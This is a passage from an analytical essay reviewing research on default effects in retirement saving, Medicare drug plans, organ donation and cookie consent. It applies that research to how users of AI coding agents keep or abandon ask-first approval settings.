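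They consider making it harder to leave the default as a remedy, but support this only where people hold mistaken beliefs, since otherwise it obstructs good decisions. For approval settings, it would also do little to offset the effort of staying, which recurs every day. If switching took five minutes instead of 30 seconds, a user who looked one day ahead without present bias would leave only if r was below 60 seconds, but one who looked ten days ahead would still leave if r was below 330 seconds. Fewer or quicker prompts would reduce the daily effort of staying.

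Another remedy is to force a choice, which may prompt people to learn. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar recommend doing this sparingly, because people stop paying attention if it happens too often. Permission prompts have this problem, since they force a choice dozens of times a day. Each prompt also concerns a particular command, so a user can answer all of them without learning anything about r.

### Attention in the laboratory

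*Defaults and cognitive effort* (Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues, 2023) examines mental effort through laboratory experiments in which people bought insurance while unsure what the plans would pay. Defaults strongly influenced purchases when people chose at their own pace, and those who took longer were more likely to move away from the default. A 2021 version, *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, describes a market in which the seller knows more about the risks than the buyers and has a reason to exploit that.

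The donation experiments by White and colleagues found little or no default effect when people had time. This may be consistent with the insurance results, because people who can decide at their own pace may still decide quickly. Insurance buyers who took longer did rely less on the default, but this is only a correlation. Buyers who already disliked the default plan may have taken longer because they had more to think about.

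*Incentives in Surveys* (2020) reports an online experiment with 864 US residents in which incentives reduced people's tendency to keep the default answer, mainly by getting them to think harder. The incentives worked for questions about well-being, which people answered quickly, but not for more complex questions about health. Extra motivation seems to help when a question takes little effort to think through, and judging whether a command is safe is often more like answering the health questions.

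Putting more effort into one decision can also leave less for other tasks. Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2022), in *Interventions and Cognitive Spillovers*, gave participants a decision task with a default and a background task at the same time. When the researchers raised the incentives for the decision task or steered attention to it, people kept the default less often and chose better, but did worse on the background task. According to the paper's summary in the AEA RCT Registry, the losses on the background task canceled out the gains from better choices, and were largest when the choices were complex and among people with fewer cognitive resources.

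Bachler, Erhart and Holzknecht (2023), in *Replication Report on Altmann et al. (2022)*, reproduced the results from the original data and found that they held in two further checks. This confirms the analysis, though repeating the study with new participants would be a harder test.

If the result carries over to agents, six seconds understates the effort a prompt requires. A programmer who stops to judge a command takes attention away from other work, and harder commands take more of it. Staying in an ask-first setting would then require more effort than the 360 seconds in the example, and more users would leave the setting.

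In *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies*, the same three economists studied the opposite change. When they simplified a decision task or gave it a high-quality default, participants did better on that task, and also on a second one because they had more attention left for it. A setting that lets an agent make routine edits without asking could have a similar benefit, but only if the edits it allows are harmless.

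## Inertia and retirement enrollment

The cost model assumes that people compare their options, even if hastily. But many people who keep a default may never have compared them, like the Afghan employees who kept a default contribution of zero but chose to save when they were required to make a choice.

Much of the evidence on inertia, whether caused by inattention or postponement, comes from American employers' retirement plans. These plans apply one default to thousands of new employees and record every change the employees make.

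### Automatic enrollment at one large firm

A 401(k) is a retirement account that American employers sponsor and employees pay into from their salaries. Under opt-in enrollment, new employees must sign up, pick a contribution rate and decide how to invest. Under automatic enrollment, the employer deducts a preset share of pay and puts it into a preset investment unless the employee objects.

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after a large US corporation moved from opt-in to automatic enrollment. Among people who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, participation was 37 percent under opt-in and 86 percent under automatic enrollment, a default effect of 49 percentage points.

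Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees were still in the plan at the default contribution rate and with the default investment. This is an early measurement, because some of them had been at the company for only three months.

Madrian and Shea attributed this behavior to inertia and to employees' reading the default as investment advice. Their comparison can't separate these explanations, because an employee who never opened the enrollment letter and one who trusted the company's judgment would look the same in the data.

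The default contribution rate matters as well as the default enrollment. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an employer that raised its default contribution from 3 to 6 percent of pay. Six percent was the lowest rate that earned the full employer match, so employees had a good reason to choose it under either default. Among employees with 15 to 24 months at the company, the split was as follows.

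| Default rate | Contributing 3 percent | Contributing 6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 28% | 24% |
| 6 percent | 4% | 49% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a quarter of employees contributed 3 percent only because the company had enrolled them at that rate, and so gave up part of the match.

### How the effect shrinks

The gap in participation narrows with time. At several other large employers, automatic enrollment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months on the job, and by 31 to 34 points after three years.

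The gap in savings narrows much more. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic escalation (a yearly increase in the contribution rate unless the employee declines it), or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance on leaving the firm, assuming 5 percent annual returns. This measure excludes employer contributions that the employee did not get to keep, and it subtracts withdrawals.

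On that measure, automatic enrollment raised saving by 0.6 percent of income, or $300 a year on a salary of $50,000. Escalation added 0.2 percent in the December 2024 version and 0.3 percent in the August version. Choi and colleagues used the same nine plans for both. The escalation figure comes from only two firms and is sensitive to adjustments for pay, age and other characteristics. Without those adjustments it would be 0.7 percent, partly because one firm's later hires earned noticeably more.

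For the four firms that introduced automatic enrollment alone, Beshears and colleagues show how the estimate falls as they take more into account.

| What the estimate includes | Increase in saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| First year at the firm, projected forward | 2.2 points |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8 points |
| Employer matches lost by leaving early | 1.5 points |
| Withdrawals on leaving | 0.6 points |

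The first drop, 0.4 points, comes from active decisions, mostly by the comparison group. Employees who had not been automatically enrolled gradually signed up or raised their rates, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. The remaining 1.2 points, three-quarters of the decline, come from job changes. Many plans let employees keep the employer's match only after they have stayed for some years. At these nine firms, between 43 and 90 percent of new hires had left within five years.

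Some withdrawals were active choices, while others happened by default. During the study period, an employer could close a departing worker's account if it held less than $1,000 and send a check, unless the worker arranged a transfer to another retirement account. Departing workers received nearly 100 percent of balances below $1,000 in cash, compared with about 50 percent just above $1,000, where employers could no longer do this. In the smallest accounts, this default often reversed the effect of automatic enrollment without the worker deciding anything. Withdrawals above $1,000 were active choices, and they were common. Even workers with $10,000 to $20,000 took out about 35 percent.

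Job changes also make defaults look weaker than they are for employees who stay. At one firm, a fifth of new hires had left by the fourth month, when employees first became eligible for the plan, so the default never applied to them.

Escalation is different because many employees did opt out of it. Earlier researchers estimated acceptance at about 85 percent, but for most plans they could see only whether employees had opted out before the first increase. Choi and colleagues checked whether contribution rates actually rose. At the five firms with escalation, 40 percent of employees accepted the first increase. In a larger group of 21 plans, acceptance was 43 percent on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third.

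Some employees who didn't accept the automatic increases had already chosen a contribution at or above the level where escalation stops. At one firm, only 17 percent of employees accepted the first increase, but 43 percent of those below that level did. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their contributions anyway, since rates rose almost as quickly among employees hired before the policy.

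Acceptance was steadier in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, at 63, 63 and 60 percent. Choi and colleagues suggest that the escalation dates may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample. If they are right, people keep a default more often when less draws their attention to it, but this is a guess about why the two sets of firms differ.

These employees weren't especially passive over the long run. Of those still at the automatic enrollment firms after five years, about half had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month, and about a third at least three times.

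### Postponement and a deadline

An employee who puts off a decision looks the same as one who is content with the default until both have to choose. Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that required each new employee to state a contribution rate by a deadline, and later replaced this active choice with opt-in enrollment. After three months on the job, participation was 28 percentage points higher under active choice. Employees under opt-in took two and a half years to reach the participation rate that the active-choice group had reached in three months.

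Nothing was preselected for the first group, so a default can't have pushed them into saving. Most of them apparently wanted to save, and the later, opt-in group wanted to as well but kept putting it off. Employees could also have taken the deadline as a sign that the company expected a particular answer. But if that had been the main reason the first group saved, the opt-in employees would have had less reason to catch up, since they had no such deadline.

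A 2001 survey at another large employer found the same gap between intention and action. Sixty-eight percent of employees thought they were saving too little, 24 percent planned to start saving more soon, and only 3 percent did.

People postpone less when there is less to do. Two large employers gave employees who weren't participating in the retirement plan a form that let them enroll by checking one box, at a preselected contribution rate and with preselected investments. Participation among these employees rose by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months. The effects of effort and postponement are therefore hard to separate in practice, since the size of a task is one reason people put it off.

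### Randomly assigned drug plans

A retirement saver who does nothing loses money slowly and may not notice for decades. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studies a default that can hurt people within weeks. It examines Medicare Part D, the US program in which private insurers cover prescription drugs for older people, and focuses on low-income enrollees who also qualify for Medicaid. They can choose among several free plans, which differ mainly in the drugs they cover.

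When someone in this group turns 65, the program picks one of the free plans at random, tells them a few months ahead, and enrolls them in it unless they choose another. They can switch in any later month. Only 16 percent chose for themselves before coverage began, and five years later, 45 percent had done so at least once. Over those five years, an average of about 0.7 percent of the people who had never chosen did so each month.

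Luck can't explain this, because most people had at least five free plans available, and a random draw would give no more than about one in five of them their favorite.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues then used a rule that changes the default. If a plan's premium rises above the government subsidy, the program moves the people it had placed there to another randomly chosen free plan unless they object. Less than 1 percent of people changed plans when their plan's premium came in just under the subsidy, compared with about 97 percent when it came in just over. Nearly all of that 97 percent changed because the program moved them, though they could have kept their old plan and its familiar coverage for as little as $2 a month. Hardly anyone objected to the move, even though a person who disliked the bother of changing plans would have had reason to.

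Part of that gap may reflect the new premium. The program didn't move people who had actively chosen the same plans, but they also became about 20 points more likely to leave when the plan stopped being free. The researchers estimate that price accounts for at most a quarter of the effect. About 99 percent of the people who accepted the move at the start were still in the new plan two years later.

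The researchers ranked the free plans by how many of each person's existing prescriptions they covered. People randomly assigned to a plan in the worst-fitting fifth cut their drug spending by 12.6 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for people assigned to other plans, but they were only about two percentage points more likely to choose a plan for themselves.

The researchers repeated the comparison for the tenth of people whose available plans differed most. The worst-fitting plans reduced these people's drug spending by almost 30 percent, while the best-fitting plans hardly changed it. Among people with the worst fit, 7.6 percent chose for themselves, compared with 3.4 percent of those with the best fit.

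A cost model could still produce these numbers, but only if the costs were distributed strangely. People whose plan fit worst lost about $1,112 in drugs and could have returned to their old plan for at most $72 a year, so staying makes sense only if the effort of switching back felt as costly as losing at least $1,040. More than nine in ten people would need a cost above that amount, about 3 percent a cost near zero, and only about 4 percent a cost in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find this implausible but concede that they can't rule it out. The argument also assumes that people value a dollar's worth of drugs at a dollar. If some of the lost prescriptions did them little good, the implied cost would be smaller and more plausible.

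The researchers also looked at people whose plans had closed, whom the program moved to a random plan unless they chose one. If choosing took each person the same effort every time, almost everyone would choose every time or never, and only about 4 percent would choose on some occasions and not on others. In fact 26.5 percent did. The researchers estimate that lasting differences between people explain a third of the variation in attention, and that passing circumstances explain the rest. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, which summarized a 2021 version of the study, only 25.6 percent of past choosers chose again when their plan closed, compared with 7.7 percent of people who had always taken the default.

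The effort of choosing may change from year to year, for instance when someone is ill, so the mixed records alone don't prove inattention. The weak response to large losses is better evidence of it.

Implied endorsement may have had some effect at first, because a person could read a letter assigning a plan as the government's recommendation. It does not explain well why someone would stay in the plan after the pharmacy has turned down a prescription.

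Laboratory participants pay more attention when the stakes rise, as they did in some of the incentive experiments on survey answers. But Brot-Goldberg and colleagues point out that an experiment already directs participants' attention to the decision. Outside the laboratory, people first have to realize there is a decision to make.

### What inertia predicts for permission prompts

A permission prompt disturbs inertia only if it makes the user think about the approval setting as well as the command. Suppose that each prompt has some small chance, p, of doing so. After N prompts, the share of users who have never thought about the setting is

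(1 − p)^N

If each approval prompt has a one in a thousand chance of leading a user to consider the setting, a user who gets 3 prompts a day has a 94 percent chance of not having considered it after 20 working days. For a user who gets 60 a day, the chance is 30 percent. Inertia should therefore keep occasional users in an ask-first default for a long time, but heavy users for only weeks. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and considering the setting doesn't always mean changing it, but heavy users would tend to consider it sooner whatever the exact figure.

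The effort of answering prompts also gives heavy users a reason to leave the default, so a higher rate of leaving among them wouldn't show which explanation is right. Counting prompts instead of days can distinguish the two explanations. If inattention keeps people on the default, light and heavy users should be about equally likely to have left by their thousandth prompt, though light users take many months to reach it. If effort is what matters, heavy users should leave after fewer prompts in total, because switching saves them more time each day.

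The drug plans are a reason to doubt that prompts break inertia so reliably. A patient whose plan won't cover a prescription has to respond, but can ask the doctor for a different drug without ever thinking about the plan. If agent users likewise deal with each command without thinking about the approval setting, p is very small, and even heavy users may put up with an irritating default for much longer than the cost model predicts. Habituation, the decline in attention after repeated exposure, would reduce p further with each week of use.

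The chance rises when the prompt itself mentions the setting. Claude Code's prompt does this by offering to approve a command and switch to auto mode with one keystroke, while a patient at the pharmacy has no such easy remedy. The design of the prompt may matter as much as the number of prompts.

Inertia is much stronger in the other direction. Prompts remind users of an ask-first default, but users in automated review or bypass mode see few prompts or none, so they usually have little reason to think about switching back until something goes wrong. The drug plans show that even a loss people notice may not be enough to make them switch if they don't connect it with the default.

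Inertia also tends to keep people in a new default when the old one changes. The Medicare program moved about 97 percent of passive enrollees by changing what would happen if they did nothing. In Britain, according to a government report that Choi and colleagues cite, the minimum pension contribution under automatic enrollment rose from 2 to 5 to 8 percent of income with no significant increase in people opting out, though opting out also meant giving up a larger employer contribution. When a manufacturer loosens the default approval setting, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, most users who never chose a setting will probably keep the new default.

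Agent users differ from the Medicare beneficiaries in this study, who were over 65 and had low incomes. Programmers change software settings as part of their work, and some will read the announcement. A looser setting is also more convenient, so inertia, effort and approval of the setting would explain equally well why most people stay in it. Requiring a random group of existing users to choose would help separate these explanations. If 95 percent of users stay in automated review after a change but only 60 percent pick it when required to choose, inertia accounts for much of the difference.

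People who deliberately keep a default are hard to distinguish from people who never chose. The Medicare program moves only people it had placed in a plan, not those who picked their own, and Claude Code's change likewise did not affect people who had already selected another mode. But the records do not show when a beneficiary studies the assigned plan and decides to keep it, as Brot-Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, a user may look at an ask-first setting, decide that it is right, and close the menu. Unless the software records that decision, a change of default will move this user along with everyone who never looked.

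## Implied endorsement and organ donation

A user who looks at an ask-first setting and decides to keep it may be treating the default as advice from the company that chose it. The user doesn't know how often the agent makes serious mistakes, but the company presumably does, so the user infers that it had some reason for making the agent ask.

Defaults can have large effects without implied endorsement. The Afghan employees knew that a lottery had set their default savings rate, and the higher default still raised participation by 40 percentage points. But endorsement, unlike inertia and effort, depends on who set the default and what people think the motive was. Users might therefore keep one company's default approval setting and change another's, even if the two settings are identical and equally easy to change.

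A default works as useful advice only if the people who set it pick the option they think others should choose, and the people deciding interpret it that way.

### What people infer from a default

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Some participants played the policymaker and chose the default. Those who were willing to be organ donors, and who thought other people ought to be, were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen. They inferred that a policymaker who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to think that people should donate. Participants drew similar conclusions about automatic enrollment in a retirement plan.

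*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports successful preregistered replications of the first three studies with 602 people in the United States. The researchers added a group that faced no default. This group still guessed at the policymaker's attitudes, and their guesses were closer to those of people who saw a "not enrolled" default than to those of people who saw an "enrolled" one. People seem to infer less when a policymaker leaves things alone than when the policymaker enrolls everyone by default.

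In *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, Tannenbaum uses a similar asymmetry to explain why people stick with automatic enrollment more than with non-enrollment by default. On his account, the two defaults differ in how much information they give about the setter's view.

The replicated studies measured what people believe about the setter, not whether that belief keeps them in the default. The 2019 meta-analysis did find larger effects where coders thought the default looked like a recommendation, but only barely. Experiments that change the setter's motives and observe what people do provide better evidence.

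### When the setter has something to gain

*Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in Bonn with 288 participants. Half of them set defaults and half made decisions. In each of 50 rounds, the decider saw either two or five cards from a set of nine and judged whether the set had more red or more black cards. The setter received a message naming the majority color, which was right 80 percent of the time, and then preselected red or black. The decider could accept the preselected color, or opt out and choose on the next screen. Nobody faced a time limit, so effort and postponement had little effect on the outcome.

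Deciders earned money for a correct answer, and the researchers varied what the setters earned money for.

| What setters earned money for | Setters who preselected the color in their message | Deciders who accepted the default |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer by the decider | 98% | 90% |
| Half for a correct answer, half for the answer "red" | 75% | 74% |
| The answer "red" | 56% | 58% |

In the middle condition, deciders did not know which kind of setter they had. Acceptance was 32 points lower in the last condition than in the first, although opting out took two clicks in each.

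Setters who earned money only for "red" preselected red 93 percent of the time, so a red default from them carried almost no information. Their rare black defaults were much better advice, since the reported figures imply that about nine in ten of them came after a message that named black. A default that goes against the setter's interest can therefore be informative even when most setters are selfish.

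Deciders also weighed the default against what they already knew. Those who had seen five cards, with at least four of the same color, almost always opted out if the default contradicted what they had seen. Those who knew less relied on the default when the setter's interests fully or partly matched theirs, and earned more by doing so. When setters were selfish, people with a moderate amount of information followed the default somewhat too often and lost money.

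Deciders in this experiment knew exactly how the setters earned their money, whereas agent users have to guess. Still, *Communicating Through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025), by the same researchers, includes a representative survey in which consumers commonly saw defaults as strategic choices by the setter. The paper also reports a second experiment in which people followed defaults more often than equally informative advice, so the information in a default doesn't fully explain its effect.

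### Registered donors and donated organs

Organ donation is probably the best-known example of a default effect. Opt-out laws, also called presumed consent, treat people as donors unless they object.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein made the case for opt-out in *Do defaults save lives?* (2003). *Does changing defaults save lives?*, a 2019 research review by Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, describes their online experiment, in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state. Some started as nondonors and some as donors, and could confirm or change that status. Others had to choose with nothing preselected. The consent rate was nearly twice as high with the donor default as with the nondonor default (95 percent higher). In this and similar experiments, people who had to choose usually consented about as often as people with the donor default. This suggests that the nondonor default held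 back willing donors more than the donor default drew in unwilling ones.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared 11 European countries. In the seven with opt-out, the average consent rate was 98 percent, and in the four with opt-in it was about 15 percent. But the 15 percent are people who signed up, while the 98 percent are people who didn't object, including anyone who had never heard of the register.

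A donor on the register is also a long way from a donated organ. Three outcomes are easy to confuse:

- Registration is the person's status on paper, which the default changes directly.
- Family agreement comes after death, when doctors in most countries ask the relatives. Steffel and her co-authors conclude that families nearly always have the last word, even where the law doesn't give it to them.
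- Donation happens only if surgeons recover an organ, which also requires a suitable death in a hospital with the staff and equipment to do it.

Most people who say yes to registering as donors don't complete the registration. Steffel and colleagues describe an experiment with 4,005 British adults who were not yet donors. When the box was preticked, 53 percent more of them agreed to visit the official register than when they had to tick it themselves, but fewer than 1 percent of all participants completed a registration. In a Dutch experiment with 2,069 adults, the donor default raised consent by 64 percent if "I don't know" answers counted as keeping the default, but by only 24 percent without those answers.

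### What happened when countries switched

Steffel and colleagues are fairly positive about the effect on donations. They found 14 studies that compared countries over time, and on average opt-out countries had donation rates about 30 percent higher. They write that the difference was consistent, though their tables list three of the 14 as showing no difference or an inconclusive one. Donations also rose in most countries that switched. The increases were large in Belgium, which switched in 1986, but three of the studies measure that one change, and none adjusted for anything else that happened in those years.

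Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Opt-out countries may also have better transplant services or different attitudes to donation, and statistical controls account for only some of these differences. Spain adopted opt-out in 1979 and now has the highest donation rate in the world, but its rate began to rise only ten years later, after it had built a national network of transplant coordinators.

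Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, avoided the problem by following each country through its own switch to an opt-out default. They used records up to 2022 from Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, and modeled each country's existing trend. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the default. The switch was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise. Donations didn't grow faster after the switch, so a gradual effect is also unlikely.

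Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, favors the model with no policy effect by roughly 160 to 1. It depends partly on how large an effect the researchers thought possible in advance, but halving or doubling their assumption did not change the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that they could use only five of 39 opt-out countries, mostly because 24 had changed their default before 1995, about when good records begin. The results therefore don't cover Singapore, Austria or Belgium, where the early studies found large gains.

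Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six places that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 (Argentina, England, the Netherlands, Scotland, Slovakia and Wales) with 18 that kept opt-in. They subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first, which cancels out anything that affected both equally.

| Donors per million people, per year | Estimated effect of the switch | 95 percent confidence interval |
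|---|---|---|
| Deceased donors | +1.21 (+7%) | −0.70 to +3.12 |
| Living donors | −4.59 (−29%) | −8.63 to −0.55 |
| All donors | −3.38 | −8.37 to +1.62 |

The result for deceased donors is consistent with that of Dallacker and colleagues. The interval extends up to a rise of about 18 percent, so a modest benefit remains possible, but it excludes the 30 percent rise from the older comparisons. All six places at first let families overrule presumed consent, so the estimate provides little evidence about the effect of a strict law like Austria's, under which doctors do not need to ask the family.

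The fall in living donors, who mostly give a kidney, is more surprising. The researchers think people hear about the new default and conclude that it has solved the shortage. In their surveys and experiments, people under opt-out believed more strongly that supply was sufficient and were less willing to donate to a friend or a stranger while alive. The size of the fall is less certain than its explanation. England, the Netherlands and Scotland all switched in 2020 or 2021, and if the pandemic disrupted living donation more there than in the comparison countries, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to the default. The researchers report that their result held up in a series of robustness checks.

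The evidence supports a large effect of the default on registration, and little or no effect on deceased donation in countries that recently switched to opt-out and let families decide. Dallacker and colleagues explain that if doctors respect whatever the dead person or the relatives have said, the default determines the outcome only when nobody has stated a preference. They cite an analysis of such cases in which switching to opt-out raises organ recovery by at most 5 percent.

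### Why a presumed choice is weak evidence

A family that has never discussed donation may look at the register for guidance. How much it learns depends on the default. Suppose, in an invented example with realistic registration rates, that 70 of every 100 people would want to donate. Under opt-in, 36 of those 70 sign up, which matches Germany's rate of 36 percent, and nobody signs up unwillingly. Under opt-out, only one of the 30 unwilling people objects, so 99 people remain registered, which is close to Austria's rate of 99.5 percent.

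| What the register shows | Chance that the person wanted to donate |
|---|---|
| Opt-in, signed up | 100% |
| Opt-in, did nothing | 53% |
| Opt-out, did nothing | 71% |
| Opt-out, objected | 0% |

Before checking the register, the family would have put the chance that their relative wanted to donate at 70 percent. Finding the relative registered under an opt-out system raises that estimate to 71 percent.

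Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, describe this as ordinary causal reasoning. A choice normally suggests a preference, but a default offers another explanation, which makes the preference less certain. They asked 120 people about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate as a snack, with one marked as the default by their parents. On a scale from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more), participants rated the preference of a child who accepted default broccoli at 2.05 and that of a child who gave up default chocolate for broccoli at 1.43. For children who took chocolate, the default made no difference (3.87 and 3.84), because participants already expected children to want it.

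The default can also change how admirable or meaningful a choice appears. Liu and colleagues cite Davidai, Gilovich and Ross (2012) and Lin and colleagues (2018), who found that people see donors as caring more about donation, or finding it more meaningful, in countries where donors have to sign up. Where donation is the default, being a donor looks more like going along with everyone else.

This can affect whether families agree to donation at the hospital. After Chile switched to an opt-out system, family refusals increased and donations fell by 29 percent over two years, though the study reporting this did not account for existing trends. In Wales, refusals did not change. Steffel and colleagues report that families are less likely to object when staff tell them what the dead person wanted, so Dallacker and colleagues suggest that governments consider registers that record an explicit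 yes or no. The design of these registers matters. After California began asking people to choose in 2011, registrations fell by 2 to 3 points relative to other states over less than a year. People could skip the question, which left them as nondonors.

The same problem affects records of approval settings. If an agent starts in automated review by default and damages a database, the user's employer can't conclude from the setting that the user decided to let the agent act without asking. A user who typed Codex's flag for bypassing approvals and the sandbox, however, clearly made a choice.

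### What endorsement predicts for approval settings

A simple example shows how much a user must trust a company for its ask-first default to work as advice. Suppose a new user thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a looser setting would suit their work better, and then finds that the agent asks first by default. A company that sets defaults for the user's benefit picks the better setting 80 percent of the time, like the setters in the card experiment. A company that only wants legal cover picks ask-first regardless. Let t be the user's probability that the company sets defaults for the user's benefit.

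If ask-first really is better for this user, the chance of seeing it as the default is 1 − 0.2t. If the looser setting is better, the chance is 1 − 0.8t. By Bayes' rule, the odds that ask-first is better are then

(0.4 / 0.6) × (1 − 0.2t) / (1 − 0.8t)

| Probability that the company set the default for the user's benefit (t) | User's resulting probability that ask-first is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 73% |
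| 80% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 40% |

In this example, the advice changes the user's mind only if t is above one half. A user who sees the default purely as legal cover learns nothing from it and still prefers the looser setting. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the general result that the same default can persuade one user and not another, depending on the motive each attributes to the company.

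Users' opinions of the company's motive will probably change with experience. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may start to think that the company is protecting itself. Distrust was more extreme in Brazil, which passed an opt-out organ donation law in 1997 and repealed it a year later, partly because people feared that doctors would put collecting organs ahead of saving patients.

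Users can also reason from the company's commercial interests. If they believe it earns more when agents run without interruption, an ask-first default is more convincing advice than a looser one because it goes against the company's interest, like the black defaults in the card experiment. But a user who thinks mainly about lawsuits would conclude the opposite, and nobody has measured which view is more common.

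An explicit recommendation is stronger evidence of a company's opinion than a default. OpenAI recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks and marks its bypass flag "not recommended", so its advice matches its default. Anthropic's current default favors automated review, and Claude Code's prompts in Manual mode offer to switch to it. Users who stay in Manual mode now go against the company's apparent advice, so endorsement should push people out of that setting, even if they trust Anthropic completely. But some will switch because the offer makes it easy, so a rise in switching wouldn't prove that users were following advice.

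Implied endorsement may also strengthen looser defaults more than strict ones. People infer less from a default that leaves things as they are, so users could infer no particular recommendation from an agent that waits for permission. A default that lets the agent act is more like automatic enrollment, and users may take it as a sign that the company is confident in the agent. This extrapolates from donor registers and pension plans. Users who know that most competing agents act freely might well see an ask-first default as deliberate.

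A company that wants users to take its cautious default as advice could explain the reason for the setting. According to *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, disclosure can strengthen a default by turning an implied recommendation into an explicit one. The American Marketing Association's *Managing Defaults* summarizes research in which explaining the reason for a default did not weaken its effect. Asking people to list reasons for preferring either option did weaken it, presumably because they relied more on their own views.

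If people give less once they think opt-out has fixed the organ shortage, persuading agent users that the default takes care of safety might lead them to neglect backups or give the agent wider access than it needs. This is only an analogy, but a company could check it by comparing those precautions across groups with different defaults.

A company could easily test the effect of endorsement itself. It could give all new users the same ask-first setting and the same way to turn it off, and randomly vary one sentence of explanation. One group would read that the security team recommends the setting for their protection, and the other that the company's lawyers require it. Effort would be identical in both groups and inertia nearly identical, so if the first group kept the setting longer, the difference would measure the effect of the perceived motive.

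## Repeated requests and privacy settings

A user who takes an ask-first default as good advice may still give it up if every prompt offers to turn it off. Privacy settings show how much these repeated offers matter, because companies don't mention some defaults but ask people to waive others many times a week.

A silent default, such as a preselected menu option that lets a chat service train its models on users' conversations, stays in force until someone finds and changes it. A repeatedly waived default protects people until they agree to give up the protection, and the company that benefits from their agreement often decides how and how often to ask. European law, for example, requires consent before a website can set tracking cookies, small files that let companies follow people across the web, so most websites there show visitors a banner asking for consent.

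### Defaults that nobody mentions

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked 277 members of an online panel whether researchers could contact them about further health surveys. Each person saw one of four versions of a tick box. The table shows how many agreed.

| Text beside the box | Box empty | Box already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | 48.2% | 73.8% |
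| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | 96.3% | 69.2% |

Ticking the "Notify me" box in advance raised agreement by 26 percentage points. An empty "Do NOT notify me" box also made contact the default, but only 3.7 percent of people ticked it to opt out, while 26.2 percent unticked the "Notify me" box. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a tick mark alerts some people that there is a decision to make, which would explain why fewer people opted out when the box was empty.

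In a second experiment, 235 people had to answer yes or no. With the plain wording, 59.9 percent agreed when "No" was preselected, 89.2 percent when "Yes" was, and 88.5 percent when neither was. Most of these people apparently wanted the surveys, and the "No" default led some of them to decline. However, they had just volunteered for a questionnaire, so they were unusually willing.

This second result has not held up well. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with 1,920 people and found no overall default effect. About 61 percent agreed to be contacted, whether or not contact was the default. The wording mattered far more. Under "Notify me", 91.7 percent agreed, but under "Do NOT notify me", where agreeing meant answering "No", only 28.9 percent did. Many people may have misread the double negative. Under the plain wording, the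 default did raise agreement slightly, from 88.6 to 93.1 percent, but agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise further. The original experiment had only about 39 people per version, so its estimate of a 30-point effect was imprecise. The tick-box experiment, which the replication did not repeat, had about 70 per version.

A recent example of a silent default comes from the United States, where websites usually track visitors unless they object. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, asked American web users what happens when they close a cookie banner with the "X" in the corner. Of those asked, 52.2 percent thought it meant rejecting cookies and 21.7 percent thought it meant accepting them, which is how most American sites treat it. The people who thought it meant rejecting cookies had the wrong idea of the default, so they weren't following the company's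 advice or weighing the effort of switching.

### What happens when refusing takes more steps

Farronato and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 563 of these users. A browser extension replaced websites' cookie banners with one of six designs, chosen at random for each new site, and passed the user's answer to the site when it could. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The table shows the results for the week of normal browsing, with changes in percentage points.

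| Banner design | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options visible, none favored | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" moved into a settings menu | +5 | −9 | +2 |
| "Accept all" moved into a settings menu | −43 | +9 | +30 |
| "Accept all" listed first | +4 | 0 | −4 |

Moving "Reject all" one click away removed about two-thirds of the refusals. It raised acceptance by only five percentage points because few people refused to begin with. Moving "Accept all" had a much larger effect, and most of the people it deterred closed the banner instead of refusing. Changing color and order had little effect.

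Other studies found that hiding the refusal button had a larger effect. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) reports a rise in consent of 22 to 23 points, and the review *SoK* (2023) gives a range of 20 to 30 points. The 2020 study had only 40 participants, according to *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024). Those 40 participants also refused 45 percent of the time when both buttons were visible, so there were more refusals for a hidden button to prevent.

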